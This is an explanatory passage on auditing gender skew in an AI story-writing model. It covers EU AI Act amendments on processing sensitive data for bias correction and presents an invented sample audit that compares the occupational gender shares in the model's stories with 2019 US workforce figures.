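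The amendments also make some audits easier. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The permission also covers other AI systems and models. It matters more for ethnicity than for gender, because EU data protection law classes ethnic origin, but not sex, as sensitive. An audit of invented characters doesn't need this permission, because they are not real people.

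A model that writes stories is not high-risk under the AI Act merely because most of the nurses in its stories are women. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion would cover a model built only to simulate populations for science, but not a recruitment tool that used the same model.

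### A sample audit report

The model in this example and its results are invented. The US workforce figures are real and are for 2019, but an actual audit should use the latest year available.

| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Women in the model's stories | Change in the skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbers | 2.7% | 9% | Narrowed |
| Carpenters | 2.8% | 12% | Narrowed |
| Photographers | 49.3% | 58% | New skew towards women |
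| Waiters and waitresses | 71.3% | 66% | Narrowed |
| Registered nurses | 88.9% | 86% | Narrowed |
| Secretaries | 93.2% | 82% | Narrowed |

The auditor could report these results as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Short stories for the public, in English, where the user has not specified gender |
| Reference | Equal shares as the target, with a tolerance of 10 points fixed before testing. US workforce, 2019, for comparison |
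| Method | 1,000 stories per occupation, in separate conversations at the default temperature: 50 from each of 20 prompts |
| Reading of gender | Names and pronouns, with a manual check of the 50 commonest names. Gender unclear in 1.5% of stories, which the auditor replaced |
| Severity | Mean distance from equal shares of 28.5 points, against 33.1 in the workforce. Mean distance from the workforce of 7.3 points |
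| Persistence | All five large skews keep their direction. Kendall's tau of 0.86, leaving out plumbers and carpenters as a pair because their real shares are almost identical |
| Level shift and slope | 0.17 and 0.64 on the log-odds scale: slightly more women overall, and smaller differences between occupations |
| Uncertainty | At most 3.1 points either way from sampling. Women's share of nurses ranged from 79% to 91% across prompts |
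| Descriptions | Not yet compared. Plumbers and carpenters need extra stories about women first |
| Finding | The model narrowed five skews but misses the target in those five occupations. Only photographers fall within the tolerance |

The finding would change with the use. If an economist were simulating a sample of American workers, the target would be the actual workforce. Under the same tolerance, every occupation would pass except secretaries, where the model's share of men is 11.2 points too high. The economist could reasonably object to that result, even though secretaries are the occupation in which the model moved furthest towards equality.

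The audit can't support conclusions about career advice or screening because none of its prompts specified gender. Testing those uses requires pairs of prompts that describe the same person and differ only in the person's group.
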